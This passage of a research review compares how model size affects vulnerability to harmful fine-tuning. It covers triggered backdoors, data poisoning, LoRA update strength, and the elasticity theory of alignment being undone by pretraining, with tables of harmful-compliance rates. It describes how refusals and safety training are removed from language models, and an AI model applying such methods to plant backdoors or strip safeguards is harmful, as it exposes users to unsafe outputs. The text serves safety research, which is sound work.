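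Shi and colleagues found that a small model does not always benefit from a stronger teacher. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on different teachers' explanations of why a request was or wasn't safe, then tested it on 250 jailbreak prompts. Smaller reasoning models were better teachers than larger ones, but a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak and sometimes gave harmful answers itself. Shi and colleagues think the strongest teachers' reasoning was too complex for the student to learn.

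This supports the idea that a small student model can fail to learn from a much larger teacher. But the students in this experiment were trained to reason explicitly about safety, and they were tested on jailbreaks, not later fine-tuning. If distillation is the cause, a distilled model should also be easier to break than an undistilled one of the same size. The Qwen3 series doesn't allow this comparison, because only its smaller models were distilled.

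### Keeping a planted behaviour behind its trigger

A triggered attack trains a model to comply when the trigger is present and to refuse when it is absent. A small model might learn only the simpler rule of complying with everything. It would then have a high attack success rate (ASR) with or without the trigger, which would make the attack more damaging but easier to notice.

In their survey, Li, Liu and colleagues observed this behavior in Llama-3.2-1B but not in the 3-billion-parameter version. But these were base models, so the smaller one may have rarely refused harmful requests even before fine-tuning.

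However, the available comparisons don't show that small models are generally worse at restricting a planted behaviour to its trigger. Tan and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter chat model kept most of its refusals when the trigger was absent, as did their 8-billion-parameter model. In *PoisonForge*, planted mentions leaked into other tasks slightly more often in Llama-3.1-8B than in Llama-3.2-3B. *ToxScreen* found high rates of untriggered harm in its larger models. The training mixture, especially the number of untriggered refusals, may matter more than model size.

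### The same recipe may change a small model more

A fixed fine-tuning recipe might move a small model relatively further from its released state. With LoRA, the change to a weight matrix is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where *r* is the rank and *α*/*r* is a scaling factor. For a square matrix of width *d*, the matrices *A* and *B* together hold 2*rd* numbers, compared with *d*² in the original, so LoRA's share is 2*r*/*d*. The table uses a rank of 8, as in the experiments of Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

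| Width | Numbers in the original matrix | Numbers LoRA trains | LoRA's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 32,768 | 0.78% |
| 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 65,536 | 0.39% |

The narrower matrix has twice the share of trained numbers, but its weights don't necessarily change twice as much. Suppose the entries of *W* and *A* have a typical size of 1/√*d*, which is common in practice, and training raises the entries of *B* from zero to a typical size of *b*. Each entry of *BA* is a sum of *r* products with mixed signs, so its typical size is √*r* × *b*/√*d*. Dividing this by the typical size of an entry in *W* gives √*r* × *b*, which doesn't depend on the width *d*. With a rank of 8, a scaling factor of 2 and *b* = 0.005, the relative change is about 2.8% at either width. A small model's weights would change by a larger proportion only if training also raised *b* more in that model or its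 original weights were smaller than assumed.

Hawkins and colleagues tested how update strength affects refusal, using scaling factors of 2 and 8. The table shows harmful compliance on English requests.

| Model | Training language | Before | Factor of 2 | Factor of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
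| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% |

The stronger update did more damage in both 1-billion-parameter models, as this explanation predicts. But the same update in English raised compliance by 35 points in Gemma and only 4 in Llama. Evidently, a model's training history can matter more than the relative size of the update, at least between these two models.

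Fine-tuning that changes a model's hidden states more also doesn't always reduce refusals more. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning shifted the difference between a model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. In both Llama models, harmful compliance rose most after the fine-tuning that caused the smallest shifts. In five of the six models, training in English caused the largest shift but often changed compliance little.

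Cao and colleagues likewise found that models could keep refusing after their hidden states had moved far. In the models that kept their refusals, the hidden states just before the answer moved by a median of 0.84 times the distance between the aligned model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. The direction of an update seems to matter at least as much as its size.

### Learning more from each example

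The most common explanation for why larger models are more vulnerable is that they learn more from each example. Bowen and colleagues propose this, citing earlier research on how language models improve with size. If this explanation is right, the same number of poisoned examples should affect a larger model more, but the size of the difference should depend on the number of examples.

A simple learning curve shows why. Let the share of refusals that an attack removes after *n* poisoned examples be

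$$d(n) = 1 - e^{-kn}$$

where *k* is the speed of learning. Suppose *k* is 0.01 for a small model and 0.03 for a large one. After 5 examples, the attack has removed 5% and 14% of their refusals, respectively. After 50, the figures are 39% and 78%, but after 500 both are above 99%. An experiment with very few or very many poisoned examples could therefore miss a threefold difference in learning speed.

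A second possible explanation from Bowen and colleagues is that safety training is easier to remove from larger models. They suggest comparing how model size affects the learning of harmful and harmless behaviours. The effect should be about equally strong for both if larger models simply learn faster, but stronger for harmful behaviours if their safety training is easier to remove.

They did not run this comparison, and their existing results don't settle the question. The slope was steeper for harmful answers than for political bias or flawed code, which supports the second explanation, but the three scores measure different things. Scaria and colleagues found that larger models also learned false answers more readily. Learning false answers required no loss of refusal, so this result supports faster learning. In pretraining, however, the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant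 across model sizes. This is harder to reconcile with faster learning, unless the extra clean text that the larger models saw cancelled out its effect.

Wan and colleagues suggested that larger models might also apply a planted rule more widely, but their own experiments gave mixed results. There is better evidence, notably from *TamperBench*, that larger models give more capable harmful answers, but this affects how dangerous a compromised model is, not how easily its refusals can be removed.

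### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a reason why safety training might be easier to undo in larger models. They argue that a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, because it was trained on far more pretraining text than alignment data. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Let *D*₁ be the pretraining data, *D*₂ the alignment data and *D*₃ a small set of new fine-tuning data. As *D*₃ grows, the model compresses both of the older datasets less well. If *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ measure how badly it compresses each of them, then under the paper's assumptions

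$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". If the pretraining set is a thousand times as large as the alignment set, new data should therefore degrade the alignment behaviour roughly a thousand times as fast as the pretraining behaviour. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring more.

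This ratio does not include the number of parameters, so the evidence about size comes from an experiment. Ji and colleagues trained Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe answers, and scored their safety. The larger the model, the faster its safety fell at first and the more slowly it fell afterwards. The same pattern appeared when they trained the models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

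This supports the view that the safety of larger models is easier to break, particularly with a small amount of harmful data. An advantage is that the researchers did the safety training themselves, so the models of different sizes did not differ in the way that released chat models can. But a larger model may also have learned more from the safe answers, so that it started out safer and had more safety to lose. Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative analysis of the effect of size to future work.

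A separate experiment in the paper shows no clear trend with model size. It used versions of a model saved at successive points in training. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one was easier than the reverse in every case, which fits the theory. If this tendency grew with size, the gap should have been wider for Llama-2-13B than for Llama-2-7B, but it was wider in only four of nine comparisons.

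Ji and colleagues also found that models trained on a larger number of safe answers lost their safety faster when then trained on unsafe ones, and ended up less safe. But Guo and colleagues found that models with more safety training kept more of their refusals after training on ordinary examples. The difference in data may explain the conflict, because unsafe answers directly oppose safety training, while ordinary examples disturb it only as a side effect.

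### Explanations that can hold together

Several of these explanations could be true at once, even if they imply opposite effects of model size. A small model may refuse fewer harmful requests before the attack, because of limited safety training, and also learn the attack more slowly. In the following invented example, the small model answers 40% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and the large one answers 2%. Both keep answering those requests afterwards, and the attack removes their remaining refusals at the speeds assumed earlier (*k* = 0.01 for the small model and *k* = 0.03 for the large one).

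| Poisoned examples | Harmful compliance, small model | Harmful compliance, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2% |
| 10 | 46% | 27% |
| 25 | 53% | 54% |
| 50 | 64% | 78% |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 100% |

The small model looks weaker after 10 poisoned examples and the large one after 50, but they look the same after 25 or 500. Researchers who tested this pair with only one poison count could conclude that the small model is weaker, that the large one is, or that size makes no difference. They could separate the two causes by testing several poison counts and reporting harmful compliance before fine-tuning.

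The possible remedies also depend on which explanation is correct. If small models are vulnerable because they received less refusal training or copied a larger model's refusals, better training could make them more resistant without making them larger. If the cause is overlap between features, more training may help less, because the model still has to fit the same abilities into the same number of dimensions.

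Overlap might explain the effect of harmless data, and elasticity the effect of harmful data. Harmless examples would then weaken safety more in small models, where refusal and ordinary abilities are more entangled, and harmful examples would weaken it more in large models, which return faster to their pretraining behaviour. The Qwen3 results on harmless data and the main trend that Bowen and colleagues found on harmful data fit this explanation. The Llama 3 results of Dombrowski and colleagues do not, because training on safe answers removed far more refusals from the 8-billion-parameter model than from the 1-billion-parameter one.
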